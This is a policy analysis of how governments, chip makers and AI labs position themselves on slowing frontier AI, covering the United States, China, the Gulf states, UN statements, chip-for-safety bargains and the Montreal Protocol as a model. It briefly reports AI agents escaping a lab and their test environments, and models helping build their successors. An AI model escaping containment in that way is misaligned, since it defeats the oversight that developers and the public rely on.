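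Trump's posts were harsher the next day, when he also phoned Huang on stage. He called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, adding that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (RedState's *Trump* (2026)). He also claimed, without giving a source, that Xi Jinping had recently promised not to hold AI back in China (Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). After dinner with Amodei on 27 September, he still argued that strict rules could let China overtake the United States (Kitson (2026), in *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*).

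Rivalry with China gives some reason to oppose a slowdown that binds only American labs. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), from Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, estimates that the American lead in frontier models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day waiting period to cause a delay of about four months, which would exceed the entire lead if China continued at full speed. If all American labs followed the 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted, the delay would use up about half the lead.

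This comparison probably overstates the danger. Slower American progress would give Chinese labs less to copy. American labs also have stronger unreleased models, which comparisons of public models don't include. Amodei hopes to lengthen the lead with tighter limits on chips for China, but the lead shrank while Washington was already tightening those limits, so this part of his plan is doubtful.

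Trump's stated reasons include economic growth as well as rivalry with China. In the same series of posts he called AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". The two reasons can lead to different policies. A president who cared only about staying ahead of China would reject a slowdown that applied only to American labs, might accept one that verifiably bound both countries, and would be reluctant to sell China good chips. A president who cared only about growth would resist any slowdown that could reduce investment, even one that also bound China, and would sell the chips.

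Trump has approved sales of the H200, and in September he dismissed the danger instead of asking China to slow down too. Both actions fit the economic reason better. The chip sales are weak evidence, though, because the H200 is two generations old and Huang argues that selling abroad keeps other countries dependent on American technology. Trump may also oppose a slowdown simply because he believes the danger is imaginary.

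Trump's economic reason also applies poorly to the proposal he was rejecting. A ban on new data centres, which some American politicians want, would directly reduce investment. Pacing of the kind Amodei proposes would leave construction and most chip orders in place, and would reduce growth by at most a few tenths of a percentage point even in a severe case. In his posts, Trump treats opposition to data centres and warnings about frontier AI as one campaign, so his strong economic case against that opposition seems to count against the warnings as well.

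He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Amodei has not called for such regulation, and labs could keep selling their existing models under the kind of rule he proposes.

Some companies that benefit from AI spending have spent years promoting the argument from rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which sells training data to labs, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, telling the president that America must win "the AI War". The argument may still be right, but its popularity in Washington is not independent evidence for it.

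### China's position and the charge of containment

The Chinese government has neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. Asked about the labs' calls on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should promote its open and inclusive development (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). He criticised how the labs made their case but did not address how fast AI should develop. Beijing does acknowledge AI security risks, and the head of its Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage them, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

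State media went much further. A Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI development (NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). China Daily described the essay as an attempt to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It added that a safety framework without China "is not quite global" (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). These papers usually stay within the party's line, but their editorials do not commit the government, so a diplomat could still accept limits that the Global Times had attacked.

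The charge of containment is accurate about one part of Amodei's plan. He wants Washington to block sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making machines to Chinese buyers, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He says openly that he wants a larger American lead. But pacing by itself does not contain China, because China would catch up if American labs slowed down and Chinese labs did not.

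Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), expects that no American company will actually slow down, because each wants the others to do so "while they keep running". On that reading, only the chip controls are real. The Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) cites the labs' growing compute, new models and preparations for stock-market listings as evidence. Since then, Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is a small counterexample. Letting outsiders verify what the labs do would test the suspicion. Amodei's plan begins with such verification, although he offers it to evaluators rather than to Beijing.

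Another expert, Liu Shaoshan, says in Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'* that when a lab describes AI as decisive for national security, investors start to see the lab as strategic infrastructure and value it more highly. This is plausible, but Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins would have the same effect.

Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, sees little common ground in these reactions for a coordinated slowdown. Trump thinks a slowdown would help China, and Chinese state media think Americans designed it to hurt China. But they are partly talking about different measures, since Trump meant pacing and the Global Times was mainly attacking chip controls.

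The United States and China have held talks on AI but have not announced any limit on how fast it is developed. After Xi visited Washington in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump said that he and Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) notes that he gave no details and that the Chinese account speaks of keeping AI under human control. Both countries could do that without slowing down. The incident channel is more relevant to pace, because a breach like OpenAI's in July could give them a shared reason to stop, and they could use the channel to tell each other.

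### What a pause would do to China's compute gap

China is much further behind in compute than in the quality of its models. Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer accelerators than Nvidia. Whether a slowdown would help China depends on whether the slowdown restricts research or compute.

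| Measure | Effect on Chinese labs | Effect on Chinese chip makers |
|---|---|---|
| Only American labs slow down | They gain time but have less to copy | Little change |
| Nobody may go beyond the best present model | They can catch up in models | Sales continue |
| All countries stop adding compute | They stay far behind in compute | They lose most of their growth |
| Tighter US export controls without a slowdown | They have fewer chips to work with | They face less competition at home |

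A limit on models alone would be the best of these for China, since its labs could close a gap of a few months while the country kept installing chips. The effect of a freeze on compute is harder to judge. It would weaken China's relative position only if China's compute would otherwise grow by a larger percentage than America's. If America has ten times as much compute as China and both double their stock, the ratio remains ten to one. If Huawei cannot expand as fast as Nvidia and its suppliers, a freeze would keep China from falling further behind.

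Chinese chip makers benefit from the shortage of foreign chips that holds back Chinese labs. In early 2026 Beijing was already encouraging companies to use domestic processors, and customs officers were delaying or refusing shipments of Nvidia's H200 (Jacobs, in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*). By August Beijing had approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company may buy up to 100,000 chips, but most of them have to stay outside mainland China, and domestic chips had meanwhile taken over the market, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

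Beijing was thus turning away compute that its own labs wanted. It may distrust American hardware, but it also seems to put an independent chip industry ahead of closing the compute gap quickly. A government with those priorities might tolerate a pause in model development but would strongly resist a limit on making chips. Amodei's plan offers it nearly the reverse, because model development continues and China gets less of the equipment it needs to make chips.

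### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states own stakes in the labs and host data centres for them. MGX, an investment firm set up by Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. It also backs Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre venture that Trump announced in January 2025. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, an AI company that invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026, shortly before xAI became part of SpaceX.

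As investors, they have much the same interests as the labs' other shareholders. If every lab had to slow down, profits could even rise for a while, because the labs would spend less on training and keep selling their existing models. But a slowdown that let competitors catch up with OpenAI or Anthropic would reduce the value of their holdings.

The Gulf states need tenants for the data centres they host. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, where G42 is building the first gigawatt for OpenAI. Humain is planning several gigawatts in Saudi Arabia, including a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI. The owner of a finished data centre collects the same rent whether its chips are used to train new models or to answer customers' questions, so a limit on research need not reduce its income while demand is high. But most of this capacity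 has not been built yet, so a halt to compute growth would leave the Gulf states with unfinished sites, while American companies would still have their existing data centres.

Cheap energy attracts data centres to the Gulf, but selling it earns comparatively little. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $440 million at an illustrative five cents each. Huang says a data centre of that size rents for at least $40 billion a year. The electricity bill is about 1 percent of that, so the Gulf states' income depends much more on who owns the buildings and chips than on who supplies the power.

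The Gulf states cannot fill their planned data centres with advanced chips without US permission. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each. That many chips would need about 70 megawatts, at roughly two kilowatts per chip including cooling, or 1.4 percent of the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus. Filling the rest would require many more export licences. A slowdown could make licences easier to get by freeing chips that American labs no longer wanted. An international agreement that tracked compute could make them harder to get, because inspectors would want to know who uses chips in third countries, and American officials already worry that Chinese companies might rent those chips remotely.

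Neither the Emirati nor the Saudi government has a widely reported position on slowing frontier AI. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) counts 128 delegations that brought up AI in September's UN debate but quotes no Emirati or Saudi speaker, so the two governments may have commented without attracting much attention. Silence would be sensible for both, because they depend on licences from an administration that calls warnings about frontier AI a hoax and own shares in labs whose leaders issue those warnings.

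## What do states with little computing power want?

Most countries neither sell AI chips nor develop frontier models. A slowdown would still affect them, because they use the models and are harmed when AI goes wrong. When their governments discussed AI at the United Nations in September 2026, most of those quoted below asked for access to the technology and a say in its rules, but took no position on how fast it should develop.

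### How unevenly countries share compute

Epoch AI surveyed the world's largest AI computing clusters in 2025 and placed about 75 percent of their combined performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. The rest of the world, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, shared the remaining 10 percent. The survey covered only a minority of the world's AI compute, so the shares are rough, but the gap is large. The United States had about 140 times as much computing performance per person as the world outside the United States and China.

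In the same year, researchers at the University of Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people but, by most estimates, less than 1 percent of all data-centre capacity.

Ownership is just as uneven. According to the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. Both groups campaign on behalf of poorer countries. The Oxford researchers reported a similar figure for data centres that rent computing power to other organisations, which may be the source of the campaigners' number. A government can tax and regulate a foreign-owned data centre on its soil, but the owner decides who may rent the chips.

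India has far more compute than most of the countries in this group, but very little for its size. By late 2025 its government was offering researchers and start-ups subsidised use of about 38,000 accelerators. At two kilowatts each, these would use about 8 percent of the power of a one-gigawatt data centre like the one G42 is building for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi.

### Why a slowdown could help or hurt

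A state with little computing power faces risks from frontier AI that it did not help create. The next agents to escape from a lab, as OpenAI's did in July, could break into a bank in Dhaka as easily as a company in California, and the bank would probably be less prepared. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) argues that when a regulator in Southeast Asia cannot evaluate a frontier model, detecting and responding to harm becomes harder for everyone. It adds that governments without their own experts cannot negotiate confidently with the labs. Slowing frontier AI by a year or two would give some of them time to train those experts.

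A slowdown would do little to help these states catch up in compute. Suppose a country has a thousandth of the leader's compute and doubles it every year. Even if the leader stopped adding chips, the country would need ten years to reach the leader's present level, because ten doublings multiply compute by about 1,000. Under Amodei's plan, the leader's compute would keep growing. The South Korean science minister's argument about catching up suits a country with its own chips and labs, but it hardly applies to Bangladesh.

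A slowdown would hurt states with little computing power mainly by delaying AI's benefits. The International Monetary Fund estimated in July that AI could add about 4 percent to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade under the right circumstances, The Straits Times reports. If that gain built up evenly, it would add 0.4 percent a year. Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day waiting period to cause a four-month delay. If the whole gain were delayed by that long, the region would lose about 0.13 percent of GDP in each year of the decade, or roughly $2.7 billion a year. The delay would be worth that loss if it lowered the yearly chance of a disaster costing a tenth of GDP by 1.3 percentage points, but nobody knows whether it would.

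The actual loss from a slowdown is probably smaller, since the speed of frontier development seldom holds these countries back. The World Bank said in August that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade, but only if they act quickly on gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. More than 600 million Africans have no electricity, according to allAfrica's *Guterres au continent* (2026). A better model doesn't help them, and clinics and schools with electricity could already benefit a lot from existing models.

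A slowdown could also change who gets access to computing power and to the best models. If it ended the chip shortage, computing power would become cheaper, and buyers who are now outbid by richer companies would gain most. But labs might keep their best models from the public for longer, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and share them only with selected partners. Countries with no lab, and no close ally that has one, would wait longest. Limits on open models would hurt them too, because a university in Lagos can run an open model on rented hardware without asking a lab for permission.

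### What governments said at the UN

Leaders began their speeches to the General Assembly on 22 September. The Security Council held a session on AI the next day, where Altman and Amodei spoke, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Eight governments' statements at these meetings fall into the following groups.

| View of a slowdown | Governments |
|---|---|
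| Support without conditions | None |
| Openness to it, with conditions | Pakistan |
| Opposition | Argentina |
| No view on speed, but demands for access, cooperation or a voice | Bangladesh, Barbados, DR Congo, India, Nigeria, South Africa |

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, came closest to supporting a slowdown. He told the Security Council that Pakistan takes the calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). He also said that humans must remain in control of limiting how fast AI systems gain new capabilities (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026), and he welcomed the recognition that competition is driving a race no one can win safely (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan warns against AI-driven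 inequality*, 2026). A government can take a proposal seriously and still refuse it, so Jahangir and Hendrix slightly overstate Pakistan's position when they write that it backed the calls.

President Javier Milei of Argentina said that government control over AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised tax incentives, limited liability for companies that work with AI agents, and no regulation in advance. His position therefore rules out a legally binding slowdown, which would restrict models before they have done any harm, but it allows labs to slow down voluntarily.

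Nigeria is the hardest to place. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Vice President Kashim Shettima, who delivered President Bola Tinubu's statement. On its own, the sentence sounds like an answer to Amodei. In the full text, which Naija News' *Full Speech* (2026) reproduces, Shettima goes on to compare AI to a knife that can kill in an assailant's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. He blames much of the anxiety about AI on distrust, and invites the world to work with young Nigerians. Nothing in the passage concerns speed. (The comparison with a knife also passes over what worries the labs most, which is that an AI system might act with nobody holding it.)

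The remaining five governments wanted a share in the technology or in decisions about it. Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka of DR Congo said that the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide" and backed a proposed fund to build poorer countries' capacity. Prime Minister Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh used a similar image and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, wanted Africa to help shape the rules, while Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted every state to have a chance to do so. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models. That position would be hard to reconcile with a foreign limit on Indian labs, but it is not an argument for or against slowing frontier AI.

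These governments may have no view on speed, or may prefer not to state one. The United States opposes a global regulator, and a small country with no AI labs of its own gains little by contradicting that position. Eight governments are also a small sample, since 128 delegations raised AI in the debate and 22 leaders backed a separate Finnish and Norwegian appeal for testing before release.

South Korea, whose science minister had just ruled out slowing down, offered to help with access. President Lee Jae-myung proposed a Global AI Hub so that "no country or individual is excluded from the fundamental benefits of AI". The idea also suits South Korea's interests, because a hub that supplied compute would have to buy accelerators, which would probably contain Korean memory chips.

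### Minerals, data centres, aid and China's offer

Some states with little computing power sell minerals that the AI industry needs. DR Congo mines about three quarters of the world's cobalt, much of which goes into batteries. In allAfrica's *'Peace Remains Only a Promise' for Millions in Eastern DR Congo*, its prime minister pointed to rising demand for cobalt, copper and other minerals, partly from AI infrastructure, and said that her country rejects a model in which it only mines the minerals while others process them and take most of the profit. SAnews' *Inequality threatens promise of development and democracy* (2026) reports that Lamola likewise wants Africans to process minerals where they mine them. Nigeria's president urged African countries to stop exporting raw materials (allAfrica's *Tinubu Calls for Fresh Push to End Exploitation of Africa's Mineral Resources* (2026)).

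A slowdown, even a worldwide freeze on new compute, would hardly change what these countries earn from mining. Most cobalt goes into vehicles and phones, and the mining company BHP estimated in 2024 that data centres accounted for less than 1 percent of copper demand. The minerals matter more as leverage, because a government that limits exports, as DR Congo has done with cobalt quotas since October 2025, can ask for refineries, training or computing power in return.

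Other governments hope to attract data centres. In October 2025 OpenAI and Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a project in Argentina worth up to $25 billion, and Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam. In May 2025 Pakistan set aside 2,000 megawatts of electricity for Bitcoin mining and AI data centres. Milei's promises at the UN suit such investors, though he was hostile to regulation long before any of them came. A halt to new data centres would cost all three countries a good deal, but they would lose almost nothing from a waiting period between models. Their interest in construction therefore gives them little reason to oppose the kind of pacing Amodei proposes.

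States with little computing power also want aid. In July the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed that the General Assembly set up a Global Fund for AI to pay for training, data and cheap computing power in every country, according to Dawn's *Don’t let AI shape humanity’s future*. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, was certain that the fund would be created but named no amounts. Governments that hope for a share have a reason to stress how far behind they are and to avoid offending possible donors on either side of the debate about slowing frontier AI.

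China offers help through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025 and plans to base in Shanghai. Dar told the Security Council that Pakistan was joining as a founding member. Members can probably expect training, support in using Chinese open models, and a seat in a forum that the United States does not lead. China cannot offer them much compute because its own labs are short of accelerators. In return, China would gain customers and diplomatic support.

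Dar's warning about "technological exclusion" resembles China's complaint about containment, and Beijing may have influenced it, since the two countries are close partners. But Pakistan had raised this concern before the debate about pacing began. In September 2025 its defence minister said that AI must not become a tool of coercion or "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. This November, in a Security Council debate on resolving conflicts at a time of fast technological change, Pakistan's ambassador repeated the demand for developing countries to take part (Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026)).

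### Chips in return for safety rules

States with little computing power might accept a slowdown if it brought them something they want. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a bargain over chips that borrows from the rules on nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may export nuclear material only to states that comply with its safeguards. Similarly, an International AI Agency would write safety rules for frontier training and check that governments enforce them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, exporting states would sell large quantities of the best accelerators only to countries that pass the agency's checks.

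The scheme needs only five exporters to take an active part: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would give each chip a unique identity, record every transfer in a registry, audit owners at random, and eventually build location checks into the hardware. Buyers could not easily prepare for a cut-off by stockpiling, because chips go out of date within a few years. A country that failed to qualify could do so later by changing its rules.

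Belfield expects critics to say that the agreement, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, unfairly divides the world into states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. Large importers without their own frontier regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent losing access. Their position is stronger now than when he wrote, because the United States has since licensed chip exports to the Emirati firm G42 and the Saudi firm Humain without any global safety regime.

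Such side deals weaken the bargain. Suppose a country could buy 35,000 chips without joining and 100,000 if it joined. Joining would get it 65,000 more chips in exchange for accepting inspections. If Washington would license all 100,000 anyway, the country would gain nothing by joining. For the bargain to hold, the exporters would have to stop selling on separate terms, and Washington could lose the 25 percent it collects on accelerators bound for China.

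The nuclear model has also been applied unevenly in South Asia. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and neither signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the group of states that controls nuclear exports, made an exception for India but has never made one for Pakistan. A Pakistani negotiator would probably ask early on who could grant exceptions to the rules on chips.

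The poorest countries would gain little from permission to buy chips because they lack the money. At Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, even a 10-megawatt data centre with about 5,000 accelerators would cost $500 million. Because the agreement restricts only large quantities, many of these countries could buy all the chips they can afford without joining. The bargain would mainly influence countries in the middle that can afford larger quantities, such as India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

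### Compensation on the Montreal model

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, drew a similar complaint about fairness. Rich countries had used most of the chemicals and were now asking poorer ones to give up cheap refrigerants. China and India stayed out. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, paid for by richer members. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every UN member ratified the treaty.

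The Fund pays the incremental cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment to use a less harmful coolant, the Fund covers the extra cost of switching. Developing countries also had ten extra years to meet the first limits. They hold seven of the fourteen seats on the committee that runs the Fund, and when the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a majority of both the developing members and the others. Countries that stay out of the treaty face a penalty, because its members may not trade the chemicals with them.

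Losses from an AI slowdown would be harder to estimate. A factory has invoices for its new equipment, while Bangladesh would be waiting for benefits that nobody can yet measure. The rough estimate for Sub-Saharan Africa is $2.7 billion a year, more than eight times the Multilateral Fund's yearly budget of about $320 million for 2024 to 2026. That is only about 0.6 percent of what Nvidia currently earns from data centres in a year.

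A fund could avoid the pricing problem by providing computing power instead of money. It would buy a set number of accelerator hours for universities, clinics and safety testers in member countries, which is close to what Bangladesh asked for. The purchases would also replace some of the orders labs cancelled, so chip firms would lose less.

Rich countries would want something for their money. A country without a frontier lab has nothing to pause, but it could host one later. Belfield warns of "compute havens", which would use loose safety rules to attract labs, as tax havens use low taxes to attract companies. A promise not to become one could be worth paying for, particularly if cheap energy or a friendly government makes a country a plausible candidate. Finding donors would be harder. Trump calls the danger a hoax, so his government is unlikely to pay other countries to accept a slowdown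 it rejects.

### What Pakistan's condition would require

Dar said that if a few set the pace of the frontier while restrictions hold others back, existing divides will worsen, and a safety agenda could become a way of excluding countries from the technology. He called this gatekeeping. The objection is to who controls the technology, and going faster would not resolve it, because a handful of companies already decide which models the rest of the world may use and when, and they would keep doing so at any speed. An agreement could partly address the objection through its rules for setting limits, selling chips, sharing models and making decisions.

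To suit states with little computing power, limits would have to fall on the leaders first. A rule that applies only above a high level of capability does not hold back anyone in Pakistan, which has no lab anywhere near that level. Amodei's waiting period would suit these states because it concerns only powerful new models. A ceiling on each country's total compute would serve them badly if it froze every country at its present share.

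Chips are a bigger obstacle, because Amodei's plan comes with tighter export controls on China. Pakistan is not the target, but its government works closely with Beijing and has good reason to expect trouble over its own licences. To satisfy Dar, a plan would have to let any country that accepted inspection buy chips, including China. Amodei's plan, which aims at a larger American lead, does not allow this. Belfield's agreement does in principle, because China could qualify by giving verifiable assurances.

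No lab should freely release a model that tests show can help people build biological weapons, and Pakistan could not sensibly ask for that. It could ask that the reasons for withholding a finished model apply in every country, and that every member see the test results. Many governments remember the pandemic when they consider access to models. Lamola has complained of the "gatekeeping of vaccines", as quoted in The Citizen's *Lamola warns of new 'scramble for Africa'*. Few people blamed safety trials for the delay. Poor countries waited because rich ones had bought the first doses, and an AI slowdown could leave them waiting behind rich countries again, even if its tests were sound.

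The demand for a say in decisions goes furthest. Dar wants governments to settle these questions in UN forums where every state takes part. Read literally, that would have 193 states negotiate how fast a few American and Chinese labs may go. Guterres has suggested starting with the countries "that have the highest capacity in the frontiers of AI". He asked them to agree on common guardrails and wants everybody on board at a later summit, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. The Multilateral Fund's voting rule offers a compromise. If decisions needed a majority among states with frontier labs and another among those without, neither group could impose its terms on the other. Bąk and colleagues suggest a more modest step, a permanent UN group on catastrophic risk with members from every region and the power to commission its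 own technical assessments. The group would not control the pace of development, but poorer countries would no longer have to rely on the labs' own account of the danger.

A universal negotiation may also take too long. Amodei's September warning about a swarm of AI agents covered only the next six to twelve months, and the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance does not meet until May 2027. The Montreal Protocol began with 24 countries and the European Community, and the others joined over the next two decades. A slowdown agreement could start just as small and still meet Pakistan's condition, as long as its founding text guaranteed later members a vote and the right to buy chips. If the founders instead granted these as favours, they would be gatekeepers in Dar's sense.

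## How well do economic stakes predict positions?

Nvidia and South Korea closely fit the hypothesis that a party opposes a slowdown more strongly the more it earns from fast AI growth. The labs fit it badly, because they depend on fast growth more than almost anyone, but their leaders were the ones who asked to slow down.

### Why some interests are louder than others

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. Suppose a rule would cost one company $8 billion but be worth $10 to each of the world's eight billion people. The total benefit would be ten times the cost. But few people would write to a minister over $10, and those who do nothing get the same $10 if others succeed. The company would bear the whole loss, so it hires lobbyists. Political scientists call the company's interest concentrated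 and the public's diffuse, and they expect concentrated interests to win more often than their size would justify.

A slowdown divides people in much this way. Everyone would get its main benefit, a lower risk of disaster, while a few suppliers would bear most of the lost sales.

Olson also argued that when the members of a group differ greatly in size, the largest often pays for the common cause and the rest free-ride. By the earlier formula, a waiting period between models would reduce Nvidia's sales by about $1.1 billion a quarter and AMD's by about $85 million. If a successful campaign against the rule cost $500 million, Nvidia would save that much in sales within six weeks but AMD only after a year and a half, so AMD does best to let Nvidia campaign. That may be why Huang argued against a slowdown at length while other chip executives talked about orders, though he may also like public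 argument more than they do.

In 1983 another American economist, Bruce Yandle, described how moral and commercial groups can come to support the same rule. Some American states forbade shops to sell alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, so the bootleggers never had to defend it in public.

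Both sides of the AI debate could contain such pairs of moral and commercial allies. Researchers who fear for human survival want a slowdown, and a leading lab might profit from one. Opponents include firms that sell chips and people who hope that AI will cure diseases. Yandle's account suggests looking closely at the details of a rule, because a commercial group cares mostly about whom the rule binds. The account does not settle whether the moral group's argument is correct.

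### Eleven parties compared

| Party | Stake in fast AI growth | Position on a slowdown | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Data centres bring in 93% of revenue | Opposes a common rule | Safety is a matter of engineering and existing law |
| Anthropic | $895.4 billion of compute commitments | Wants common pacing, but no pause | AI is speeding up its own development |
| OpenAI | Depends on ever more compute and investment | Supports pacing in general terms | Society needs time to adapt |
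| South Korea | Chips make up 52% of exports | Will not slow down itself | Followers have to catch up |
| Taiwan | Chips and servers dominate exports | None stated | Companies report steady orders |
| United States | Boom has raised GDP by about 0.6% | President opposes it | Rivalry with China, economic growth |
| China | Growing AI and chip industries, little compute | None stated | Objects to containment |
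| United Arab Emirates | Shares in three labs, planned data centres | None on speed | AI must stay under human control |
| European Commission | Europe mostly buys frontier models | Supports pacing | Hacking and self-improving models |
| Pakistan | Very little compute | Open to it, with conditions | Pacing must not become gatekeeping |
| Argentina | Hopes to attract data centres | Opposes binding rules | Regulation limits what others can create |

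Eight of the eleven actors have taken a position. Nvidia, South Korea, the European Commission and Pakistan fit the hypothesis, while Anthropic and OpenAI contradict it. The United States and Argentina oppose a slowdown more strongly than their stakes would suggest, since the kind of pacing proposed would cost the United States little and Argentina almost nothing. The hypothesis therefore fits four of the eight, which is no better than a coin toss, or five if the American boom counts as a large stake.

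Economic stakes predict positions imperfectly, partly because "slowing" covers several proposals. Argentina and the United Arab Emirates have much more to lose from limits on data centres or compute than from the pacing Amodei proposes. Beliefs matter too, as President Milei's long-standing hostility to regulation shows.

The eight positions also influence one another. Trump phoned Huang on stage to agree with him, and the European Commission's position relies heavily on what the labs told it. The eight positions therefore provide less evidence than eight independent ones would.

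### Europe's case for pacing

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament on 16 September that she would invite the main labs for talks. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) gives the purpose as discussing how Europe can support the industry's own efforts to pace the frontier. (Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) describes this as backing a pause, which is more than the labs had asked for.)

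Von der Leyen's main argument for slowing self-improving AI was the risk of hacking. She said that models now in development will make attacks possible on a scale nobody expected, and that adversaries will soon have these models, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She also mentioned AI agents that had escaped their test environments and models that help build their successors.

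In the same speech, von der Leyen expressed an economic view that implies pacing would cost Europe little. She said that Europe need not develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it, according to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). A year earlier, the Commission had called European AI essential to the continent's independence. Now it expects to gain from using AI in factories, hospitals and farming, and much of that work could go ahead with existing models. If frontier models improved more slowly, the direct cost would fall mostly on American labs.

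Europe also wants to catch up. A planned EU law is meant to triple the bloc's computing capacity, and a slower frontier would give European developers more time to use it. Two stakes therefore favour the same position, and no one can tell from the speech which of them mattered, if either did. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found her praise for guardrails ironic because the Commission had been working with the industry to loosen EU digital rules. European firms would benefit from having lighter rules at home while the leaders abroad slowed down.

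Von der Leyen's own explanation was that the chief executives of the leading companies had called for a slowdown, and that governments should be as clear as the people who build the technology. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". If the labs exaggerate the danger, the Commission has repeated the exaggeration without checking it.

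### The Finnish and Norwegian appeal

Five days later Finland and Norway launched an appeal that offers a second test of the hypothesis. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify them, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

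Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission supported the declaration at its launch. The leaders of the United States and China were not among them. Chip-making states were divided, both then and on 9 November, when President Macron of France presented a similar declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

| Chip-making state | Main role | Finnish and Norwegian appeal, at launch | Paris Call |
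|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Signed | Signed |
| Singapore | Chip factories and equipment | Signed | Did not sign |
| South Korea | Memory | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Japan | Equipment and materials | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Taiwan | Fabrication of accelerators | Did not sign | Did not sign |

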